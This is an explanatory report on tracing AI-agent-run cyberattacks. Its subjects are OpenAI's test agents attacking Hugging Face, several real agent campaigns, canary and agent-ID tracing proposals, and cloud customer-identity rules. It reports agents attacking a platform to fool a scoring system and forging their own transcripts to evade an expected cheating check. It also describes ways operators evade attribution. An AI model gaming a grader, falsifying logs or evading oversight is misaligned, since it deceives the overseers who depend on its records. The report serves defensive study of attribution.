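
All 700 agents belonged to OpenAI, so none of this affects the finding about the operator, but it does matter for stopping the agents. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

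### Transcripts that the agents falsified

A transcript of an agent's reasoning and actions should be the best evidence, because it can show why the agent did something as well as what it did. Hugging Face, whose logs could not have established the agents' motive, believed that they were there to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

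Some of the transcripts contain false entries. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain clear cases. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this, so the share of individual entries that are false is far smaller than 7 per cent. The agents also had to prepare the trick in steps that the transcript does record. The investigators could not rule out subtler forgeries, which would be harder to find.

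OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but the transcripts it gave the investigators contained altered results. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that the agents never touched, but OpenAI does not say in its report that it does.

In the hospital case, this would especially weaken the model vendor's evidence. If an agent controls the machine that runs its commands, the results in the vendor's log may be false, and the vendor would need the compute provider's or the hospital's records to check. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to get a better score, and the investigators found no sign in their reasoning that they meant to deceive people. But an operator who wanted to mislead the police could instruct an agent to falsify results in the same way.

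### How far to trust the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits on their work. They had six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI chose to give them. On the first visit, this was a selection of about 285 transcripts. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI later gave them a much larger set. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

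The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. These problems probably affect the account of the agents' motives more than the approximate number of agents, which the investigators could check against the message board. Hugging Face also relied on a model for its reconstruction, which calls for the same caution wherever its platform logs do not confirm the model's findings.

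OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their work is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but it does not verify OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in June or how they made the connection in July. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

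### If OpenAI had not called

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July because it had found another company's credentials and wanted them replaced. From Hugging Face's answer, OpenAI learned that its own agents were the intruders. It told Hugging Face and made the matter public the next day. By then Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and the attack was in the news, so silence would have been risky. Even so, OpenAI could have cancelled its tests, deleted the files and said nothing, and it is unclear how long anyone else would have taken to find out.

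The remaining, slower route was to ask Organization 1 for the addresses used to access the account, and Modal for traffic records from the container. Some of those records might have pointed to OpenAI, while others would have led to the relays and public web services that the agents used. Success would have depended largely on whether the records still existed and whether each company agreed to search them. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, nothing that Hugging Face had published ruled out a Chinese company's model as the source.

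## How are agent-run attacks traced when the operator hides?

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI got in touch. A thief or a spy won't come forward, so investigators have to work from what the operation leaves behind. In the best-documented deliberate attacks of 2025 and 2026, the most useful evidence came from model vendors' account records and from servers that attackers had left open to the internet. Victims' own logs, which are all the hospital has, were less useful for identifying the attackers.

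### Five operations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about thirty targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

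The account attribution is solid, because Anthropic hosted the model and could see which accounts gave the orders. The sustained rate of several requests per second is also good evidence that an agent did most of the work. But Anthropic publishes no evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state. The tools were mostly standard open-source software that anyone could have used. The targets do fit state espionage, and Anthropic may have sign-up details or government tips that it chose not to publish, but outsiders have to take the claim of state involvement on trust.

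Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the same campaign only "suspected" state-sponsored. It also covers a group called GTG-10007, whose operators Anthropic learned more about. They spoke Chinese, probably lived in Changsha, and used Claude against roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic does not explain how it knew this, but the information may have been in their accounts, since people often ask chatbots for help with coursework and job applications. It is still unclear whom the students worked for, if anyone. Their agents collected material that fits the priorities of Chinese state intelligence, but their hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China.

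Acronis, a security company, traced an operator from a server he had left exposed. He ran BOSSAI, a set of twelve agents, against hundreds of organisations in at least eleven countries. The server held more than 90,000 files, including his command history, the agents' conversations and the victims' data. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the researchers are highly confident that the operator is one person based in Hualien City, Taiwan. In *BOSSAI*, Acronis presumes that he wanted money but leaves open whether he had any affiliation.

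Google's analysts had less evidence for tracing exploit_agent, a system that found and exploited flaws without a human in the loop. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian-language comments in the code. Google named no group or state. The attackers' staging server, where they kept victims' data, suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

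A July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which used up to eight agents at once, left similar evidence. The Israeli security company Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files the operation had generated. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream's language analysis suggested a Chinese-language operator, but Dream did not link the attack to a state or a known group. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream could not determine which model the agents used.

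| Operation | Investigator | Main published evidence | How far attribution got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Its own account records | The accounts, plus a state sponsor for which Anthropic prints no evidence |
| GTG-10007 | Anthropic | Probably its own account records | Two individuals, but not whom they worked for |
| BOSSAI | Acronis | The operator's open server | One person in a particular city |
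| exploit_agent | Google | Code comments and a staging server | A machine and a language |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Dream | An archive of the operation's files | A language |

Investigators probably succeed less often than these cases suggest, because companies tend to publish investigations that found something. An operator who secured the server and used no commercial model might never have appeared in the table.

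### Servers and addresses

Attackers often reuse servers, domain names and tools, and investigators use these overlaps to group incidents. Trend Micro, a security company, compared its own data with technical indicators in a published report that described intrusions against government bodies in Mexico. It confirmed that a group it was already tracking had carried out the intrusions. A match like this links incidents to each other but does not identify the operator.

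Overlaps in hosting and registration sometimes lead investigators to a company. Anthropic investigated about 70 news websites that looked independent and found that they shared hosting and had all been registered from France within ten weeks. It traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that was using Claude to mass-produce political articles. It could not confirm which customers had commissioned the work.

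Disposable machines weaken this method because their addresses soon belong to someone else. Agents weaken it further by taking over the tedious work of replacing infrastructure and malware. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used agents to register domains, set up servers and rebuild any malware that security products had begun to detect. But an operation still needs a server to store what it steals, and that server will usually outlast the machines used in the theft. Investigators learned most about exploit_agent and BOSSAI from such servers.

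Similarities between attacks can also mislead investigators. OffSeq's *10 Things I Hate About Attribution* summarises a comparison of two groups with similar infrastructure and delivery methods. The comparison gives four possible explanations for the overlap, ranging from a shared outside supplier to a single group using two names. Differences are becoming less reliable evidence too. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) treats a campaign as separate from an earlier one because the infrastructure, tools and targets were different. The two may well be separate, but an operator whose agents can rebuild a toolkit overnight could look like two groups.

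### Language, style and skill

Investigators have long used the language of code comments, which are notes for human readers, as a clue. A model can write comments in any language, but it usually uses the language of the person it is working for, so they can still be informative. One of exploit_agent's configuration files contained an instruction in Russian to enter access keys there and not in a chat. A coding assistant could have written this for a Russian-speaking user. It could also have come with a tool that someone else wrote, in which case it shows little about who ran the attack.

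Coding style has helped distinguish one programmer from another, but the style of model-written code may reveal only that a model wrote it. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) lists the tutorial-like explanations, textbook formatting and invented severity score that helped Google conclude a model was involved in writing one criminal group's program. These features would look much the same whoever had asked for the program.

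Ready-made attack frameworks have a similar effect on whole operations. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attacker's server that held reports on at least 19 organisations, all in the same format. TrendAI, a division of Trend Micro, attributes the shared format to the open-source CyberStrikeAI platform, though an investigator might once have taken it for the habit of a disciplined team. TrendAI found no evidence that this attack and two others on Japanese organisations had the same operator. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* likewise describes separate attackers who used the same agent framework.

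Sophistication is also no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, according to Anthropic. A complex, well-resourced operation used to suggest a state, but in 2026 Anthropic found a lone hacktivist, a criminal group and a Russian spy operation all running campaigns of a kind that would previously have needed a team. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, it found that how well operators coordinate their agents now separates high-risk from low-risk operators better than technical skill does.

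Agents leave many traces. Otto reports that Google's analysts think these tools give up stealth for speed. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that agents in the campaigns it tracked used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Investigators can use such traces to recognise an agent, and perhaps the framework it ran on, but other operators may be using the same framework. The traces may also be incomplete. One script found with exploit_agent deleted backdoors that rival attackers had installed, along with some of the evidence of who else had been there.

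The choice of victims is another traditional clue, since spies and thieves usually want different things. It is less useful when agents choose some of the targets. BOSSAI's operator had told his agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base as out of scope. An analyst who saw only the list of victims could have mistaken the agents' decision for the operator's and drawn conclusions about his motives from it.

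### Operators' mistakes

Like BOSSAI's operator, others also left something exposed. A French-speaking criminal known as frkoo, among other names, used ten rented Amazon machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials. Anthropic reports that frkoo exposed the address of a staging machine and the access tokens of several Telegram bots. TrendAI's three Japanese cases also came from exposed servers.

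This kind of mistake reveals more when the operator uses agents, because agents write so much down. A model does not remember earlier sessions unless the framework saves notes for it, so operators keep files of targets, stolen credentials and standing instructions. GTG-10007's operators kept such files throughout their campaign. Anyone who finds these files can see what the operator asked for.

The files still need to be checked against other logs, as OpenAI's transcripts did. GTG-1002's agents frequently overstated their findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that did not work. During the BOSSAI campaign, a scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre.

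### Payments and accounts

Payment records, which should lead to a person, often fail to identify attackers who use stolen access. Programs call hosted models with an API key, a secret string that identifies which account to bill. Thieves find keys in public code, apps and websites, or take them during break-ins. The thief gets free computing, and the vendor's records link the attack to the key's owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to attack European political parties and media, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

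Criminals still have to receive money somewhere. One attacker, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne by reporting security flaws to two companies while also extorting them. HackerOne runs companies' programmes for rewarding people who report such flaws. If the claim is true, someone has a record of where the money went, and that record is likely to be a better lead than any network address.

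The vendor's account records are most convincing when an outside source confirms them. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and operators hide behind relays, foreign phone numbers and a series of accounts. Its investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe that finding than the one about GTG-1002.

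### Planted clues

A false flag is evidence an attacker plants to get someone else blamed. The best-known example in cybersecurity is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its developers had copied hidden metadata from the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the metadata did not match the rest of the program. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

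That forgery took expertise, and the forgers still got a detail wrong, but anyone can have a model add Russian comments to code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts by assuming a 25 per cent chance that an attacker speaks Russian, and that Russian comments appear in 90 per cent of attacks by Russian speakers and 5 per cent of other attacks. Finding such comments multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:3 to 6:1, which raises the probability to about 86 per cent. If other attackers start planting Russian comments in 30 per cent of their attacks, finding them multiplies the odds by only three, which raises the probability to 50 per cent.

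The published agent cases contain more evidence of operators removing clues than of planting false ones, though asking an agent to plant them would be just as easy. In influence operations, Anthropic saw people ask Claude to remove signs of automated writing, and saw them strip metadata and codenames from the work before delivering it.

Some evidence is still hard to fake. An agent could write thousands of convincing conversations for an investigator to find, but the times in them would also have to match the logs of many victims, and the simplest way to make them match is to carry out the attacks. Comparing the conversations with victims' logs could therefore firmly establish that a server like BOSSAI's ran an operation. It would be weaker evidence of who owned the server, because a real attacker could still plant false clues about the owner's language, home town and working hours.

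### From evidence to blame

Rid and Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. They divided it into a technical question of how an attack happened, an operational question of what the attack was, and a strategic question of who was responsible and why. The certainty needed depends partly on the political stakes. Egloff, in *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2020), distinguished working out who was responsible from naming them publicly, which has its own political purposes.

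The attack on Taiwan's government shows how a cautious finding can become overstated when others repeat it. Dream found signs of a Chinese-language operator, but TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* opens by stating that China launched the attack. Most people in Taiwan also speak Chinese, and BOSSAI's operator attacked Taiwanese emergency services from inside Taiwan, so the language evidence doesn't establish that China was responsible, though it may well have been. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an agent had been used against government bodies but did not say where the attack came from. Google was similarly careful about exploit_agent, and Russian-language comments would not have supported a stronger claim.

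Given time, governments can trace an operation further than security companies can. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains belonging to a scanning platform and a relay network. According to Lee, they linked both to a group working for a contractor in Nanjing, whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Studying code comments would not have revealed those clients. The group had been active since May 2018 and had built its tools before agents were available.

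### Models that no vendor hosts

Chocron and colleagues set aside locally run models, which leave no vendor log. BOSSAI partly supports their view that even malicious operators prefer hosted models, since its operator used commercial models to build his infrastructure. But those models refused to carry out attacks, and several asked for proof that the work was legal, so he ran the attacks almost entirely on local models with their safety training removed. Acronis found these less effective and prone to mistakes, but they still reached data or systems at about ten organisations.

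Like him, Exploit_agent combined leading models with locally hosted ones. Cisco Talos, another security research group, watched an attacker abandon a restricted model for an uncensored version that completed the task. Refusals make attacks harder, but they also give determined operators a reason to move to models that no vendor can monitor. A vendor may still have records of the earlier, more innocent-looking work, as it probably would in the BOSSAI case.

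A capable model needs powerful hardware. An operator who rents it will have an account with a compute provider, but doesn't need one if they use stolen hardware. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google suspects that a China-linked group, UNC6508, broke into other organisations' cloud systems to run an open-weight model. The victims might notice the intrusion from an unexplained bill for processors.

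Investigators also have trouble getting evidence from the companies behind some hosted models. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind the models do not report criminal misuse. Those companies may have good logs, but investigators in Taipei or Washington are unlikely to see them.

If the agent uses a hosted model, a vendor has a copy of its conversations however careful the operator is, but with a local model the operator may have the only copy. Acronis could read BOSSAI's conversations because its owner had left the server open, and the hospital could not count on another operator making the same mistake. The compute provider would still have its records, whichever model the agent used.

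## Can an agent be traced through its model calls or an identity it carries?

Anthropic could trace GTG-1002 to particular accounts because it noticed the misuse on its own service. The hospital, by contrast, knows about the harm but not which vendor or account was behind it. Researchers have proposed two ways to trace an agent in this situation. Investigators could mark something the agent reads and ask model vendors to look for the mark in their logs, or agents could carry an identifier that they show to the services they use.

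### What a vendor's log can prove

A vendor's log of model calls normally includes the operator's instructions, so it could show whether the hospital's visitor was looking for patient records or waiting times. The compute provider's records contain no such instructions.

The log has weaknesses too. The vendor sees only what the operator's software sends, and that software may have shortened or reworded the original text. The logged results of the agent's commands may be false, as some were in OpenAI's transcripts. The account may belong to someone whose key was stolen.

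A vendor also has to find the right session. If the hospital asked every vendor to search for its web address, the results would include sessions from the many patients' assistants that had also looked up the hospital. Investigators need a search term that only the harmful agent is likely to have read.

### Planting a canary

The canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose has five parties: the operator, the agent, the victim, the vendor and an authority. The victim sees only the harm, and the vendor sees only the model calls and the account behind them. The authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for victims and has a working relationship with vendors. It can interact with the agent but can't see the model calls.

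Suppose an agent is messaging the hospital's patients and pretending to be its billing office, and one patient tells the police. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The police take over the patient's side of the conversation and send a message containing a canary, such as a made-up reference code.
2. They note when the agent received it. They then send the vendor the canary and a narrow time window, just wide enough to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
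3. The vendor searches the inputs of every session that was active in that window. The search runs on the vendor's own systems, so the police see nothing from unrelated sessions.
4. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. The vendor can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the results to the police.

The police won't usually know which vendor the agent uses, so they have to ask each of them.

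An agent that doesn't accept messages is harder to mark. The authority has to predict where it will go next and plant canaries there that trigger an alarm when read. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

At the hospital, the forty machines were gone after ten minutes, too soon for anyone to plant a canary in response. But Chocron and colleagues point out that any long enough text can serve as a canary if it is unique within the time window. The hospital could therefore prepare by putting a new random code in every page it serves and logging which visitor received it. If the agent passed one of those pages to its model, the vendor's log would contain the code. But the code might never reach the vendor if the agent ran a script that read the pages and returned only a summary.

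A match shows that a session read the marked text, not that it did any harm. It is strong evidence when only one visitor received the code and that visitor also sent the suspicious requests. A canary on a public page is weaker evidence because harmless agents may read it too.

### Why some canaries are hard to remove

A reference code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. A phone agent's speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, or the agent may replace earlier messages with a summary. An operator who expects canaries can also use software to reword all incoming text. Chocron and colleagues call canaries that rely on exact text "lexical" and recommend them only for tracing operators who are not trying to hide.

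For operators who are, they propose semantic canaries, which depend on what the text means or how it is organised, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many sessions will share any one such property, so the authority uses a combination. It lists candidate properties, secretly picks a few at random, and has a model work them into the text so that they look natural. The vendor runs a classifier, a small program trained to recognise the properties, and reports any session that contains enough of them.

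If the police, playing the patient, sound anxious, keep returning to an insurance claim and ask for everything twice, rewording their messages won't remove these traits. Software that did remove them would give the scammer's agent a false picture of the person it was trying to manipulate. The central idea is that the canary consists of information the agent needs, so removing it should make the agent worse at its job.

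Keeping the choice of properties secret makes identification harder to evade. There are 142,506 possible sets of five from 30 candidate properties. If three matches are enough to identify a session, an operator who knows the 30 candidates but not which five were chosen has to suppress 28 of them to be certain of avoiding identification.

### How well canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and break-ins. They had a model write 200,000 twelve-turn chats and planted canaries in the human side. They marked 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For the break-ins, they built an agent that tried to solve 15 practice hacking exercises and planted canaries in the pages it read.

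Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when operators did nothing to remove them. The search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier that the practice servers sent. Ordinary processing of web pages removed some codes, but the most durable ones still reached the model more than 60 per cent of the time, even when another model first extracted the page's content. In the break-in exercises, codes in file names and visible text were more likely to get through than codes in hidden parts of the page.

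The results for semantic canaries varied more. In the table, each marked item has five planted properties.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Break-in exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties needed for a match | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Marked items found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting by someone who knows the list | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
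| Unmarked items wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Detection was most robust for web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text. It was least robust for conversations, which is a serious weakness because fraud usually depends on conversation. Planting more properties in each conversation helps. With nine, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100 to 84.7 per cent. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer would probably need. But the researchers did not measure this damage with five properties, where rewriting was most effective, so it is unclear whether escaping detection in that case would make the messages much less useful to a scammer.

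The evidence from the break-in exercises is also mixed. With seven planted properties, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 31 to 9 per cent. However, without rewriting, the rate ranged from 21 to 50 per cent depending on how many properties were planted, compared with 46 per cent on unmarked pages. With so few sessions, some of the fall could be chance. The marked pages and exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find a property, and no test corrected for this.

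Ordinary text contains the same properties, so an operator who instead refused any input that might be marked would also refuse genuine input. With nine planted properties and a threshold of six, a cautious scammer would have to abandon 84 per cent of genuine conversations, and so most of the income.

### How many innocent sessions match?

Suppose a vendor has 100,000 sessions in the time window, and one session in ten has each property, independently of the others. The average number of innocent sessions that have all *k* planted properties is then:

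100,000 × 0.1^*k*

Four properties leave ten innocent matches. Six leave 0.1, or about one for every ten searches.

Requiring all six properties is risky, though, because the vendor will miss the right session if the classifier overlooks one. Requiring only five raises the average number of innocent matches from 0.1 to 5.5.

Real properties are also not independent. In the break-in exercises, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of the 28 candidate properties in an unmarked session, or 22.5 per cent. If the properties occurred independently at that rate, about 0.8 per cent of unmarked sessions would match at least five of seven chosen properties. Chocron and colleagues measured 3.8 per cent, nearly five times as many, though their sample was only 150 sessions.

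At the rates in the table, 100,000 innocent conversations would produce 1,500 false matches, and 100,000 web pages would produce 10,600. Requiring six of nine properties reduces the false matches among conversations to about 200, but finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The real numbers of false matches may be lower, because much of a vendor's traffic looks nothing like a conversation with a scammer.

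The police could also mark the same conversation twice, using a different set of properties each time. If the two results were independent, the expected number of innocent matches would fall from 200 to 0.4, and the chance of finding the right session both times would be about 62 per cent. But a session that matches once by accident is probably more likely than others to match again. A semantic match is therefore best treated as a reason to examine a session. The vendor can then check whether its log follows the same course as the conversation the police had.

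Searching for exact text takes less time than these numbers might suggest. In a benchmark on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions, so 100,000 should take about eight times as long as 13,000. Searching the vendor's stored tokens, the pieces a model divides text into, was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. The benchmark did not cover semantic canaries, which require the vendor to run a classifier on every session and keep the necessary data until a request arrives.

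The protocol is still a proposal. The experiments used small models that the researchers could run themselves, and no vendor searched its live customer logs.

### Giving agents an identifier

An agent would carry an identifier wherever it went, unlike a canary, which works only where someone has planted it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which roughly means each chat session. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane rather than a type. The ID would combine a unique code with details such as who deployed the system, its safety certificates and any earlier incidents. It could also link an agent to others it had created, so if one agent had started forty more to probe the hospital, an investigator could follow the links back to the first.

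Existing labels are less precise. A user account covers all of a person's sessions, and an API key identifies a customer to only one service. An agent's network address may help, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the address may not reliably identify an instance.

An ID is useful only if others can check it. Chan and colleagues describe three ways to cheat: altering an ID in transit, forging one, and attaching another agent's genuine ID. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever issued the ID. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, and thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on their requests.

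Some of the technology for identifying agents exists. SPIFFE, a published standard, gives a program a cryptographic identity that other programs can check. Google's Agent2Agent protocol has each agent publish a card that lists its abilities and how to log in to it. But Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents that delegate work through this protocol leave no cryptographic proof of who is accountable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

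US standards work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST invited comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, audit their actions and prevent anyone from later denying those actions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing login standards instead of inventing new ones, and would examine logs that link an action to an agent's identity and then to the person who authorized it.

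China went further in June 2026 by releasing seven national standards for connecting agents, including a common system for managing their identities, as Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that the standards are guidance and that the first batch of identity codes went to more than 2,000 agents in important industries.

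Two more Chinese systems are already running. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, is testing a network that registers agents and checks their identities. The trial began in Beijing and reached Xiamen in September, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) in the local newspaper 厦门日报. In October the institute invited outside companies and developers to apply, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* in the financial newspaper 证券时报. That month Alibaba Cloud and China's internet registry announced a platform that ties an agent's identity to a domain name and keeps a tamper-resistant record of registrations. It is available on Alibaba Cloud's website, according to *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) on the technology site IT168.

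The reports present these systems mainly as a way for companies' agents to find and trust each other. None of the reports describes an investigator using a code to trace a harmful operation.

### An identity split between two agencies

Another Chinese system uses a design that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. It is meant to make agents traceable without revealing their owners to the services the agents use. Some of these researchers work for the bodies that run the system.

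A person proves their identity, with a face check, to a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. That service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, which is under the country's economic planning agency. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. When the agent calls a service that requires identification, it presents proof of this credential, and the service keeps a record. For companies, the check uses the official register of organisations instead.

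Neither agency alone can link an agent to its owner. The Center can match the agent to a reference number but doesn't know the owner's name. The ministry can look up the name from that number, but it doesn't know about the agent. To trace an agent, a legal authority must order the Center to hand over the number, then order the ministry to identify the person.

This protects people from a dishonest employee or a leak at either agency, and from curious companies, but not from the state. He and his colleagues acknowledge that both agencies belong to the same government, which can compel both, and that no technical control would block an improper request. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace.

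The design also has gaps when used to find who is responsible. A person who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay one person to act as a front for hundreds. An agent's helpers can share its key, and a trace then leads to the group without showing which member acted. An agent can also do harm without presenting a credential, since registration is voluntary and services decide whether to ask for one.

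He and colleagues said in 2026 that the system was built and due to launch in the third quarter of that year. No launch seems to have been publicly reported since. Their paper contains no data on the system's use, and outsiders cannot test it.

### Four operators

A careless company is the easiest operator to trace. Suppose the hospital's visitor was the website that compares waiting times, using a hosted model under its own name. The company would have no reason to filter what its agent read, so the vendor could probably use a random code on the hospital's pages to find the right account. The vendor could then contact the company without telling the hospital who it was. An identifier would be quicker, but only if the company had registered its agent and the hospital's website required proof. Few public websites have much reason to turn away visitors who don't identify themselves.

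The attack on Hugging Face was also unintended, but it is an awkward case for the protocol because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. A request from Hugging Face would have asked OpenAI to search for evidence against itself, and OpenAI would have had to include its internal tests in the search. Chocron and colleagues assume the vendor is honest. OpenAI may well have been, but the protocol gives outsiders no way to check.

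If a fraudster uses a stolen account, a canary leads to the account's owner, who is another victim. The vendor can still disable the stolen key, and its log may contain the fraudster's instructions and help investigators find other victims. But the log won't name the fraudster, who can switch to another stolen key. An identifier tied to a private key on the owner's machine is harder to misuse, because someone who steals the owner's password to a model vendor's website doesn't get the private key. A fraudster who breaks into the machine may get both the password and the private key. In the Chinese design, the authorities could then revoke the credential, and services that check it would reject the agent's next call.

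A foreign vendor can detect a canary as easily as a domestic one, but it has to agree to look. Police in the hospital's country may have no working relationship with the vendor, and a court order from that country may not bind it. If one vendor refuses, a search that finds nothing at the others proves little. Identifiers also depend on cooperation between countries. He and colleagues say that identities issued in China will not automatically be valid elsewhere, and that there is no international agreement on recognising agent identities. They predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse to trace agents for countries without them, and argue that these countries should refuse.

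Several real attackers have run open-weight models on their own hardware, which leaves no vendor log to search. If someone uses a company that hosts open-weight models, the protocol can still work, because that company is then the vendor. Identifiers do not depend on who hosts the model. In the Chinese design, the agent and its key are on the owner's machine, so an honest person could register a local model like any other, but a thief would not register. Services could refuse all unregistered agents, but an agent that opens a hospital's web page can look much like a person using a browser. If the thief rents machines, the compute provider's customer records may be the best remaining lead.

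## What must cloud providers know about their customers?

American cloud providers largely decide for themselves what to ask a new customer. The US Commerce Department asked the industry about this in 2021 and learned that providers collected no standard set of information. They normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, both of which can belong to somebody else. If the hospital's provider had asked for nothing more, a court order might produce only a throwaway email address and the name of someone whose card had been stolen.

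A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to identify its customers and check the information they give. Banks have followed such rules for decades. The United States has drafted one for cloud providers but seems never to have adopted it, while India and China already require identity checks.

### The American proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules making US providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasons in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign attackers were using American machines for theft and espionage, then moving quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so legal demands for a customer's name could fail to produce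 one.

Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI called for providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau published a proposed rule covering both orders on 29 January 2024.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The duty to identify foreign customers therefore still has a legal basis, but the provisions on resellers abroad and AI training relied mainly on the revoked order.

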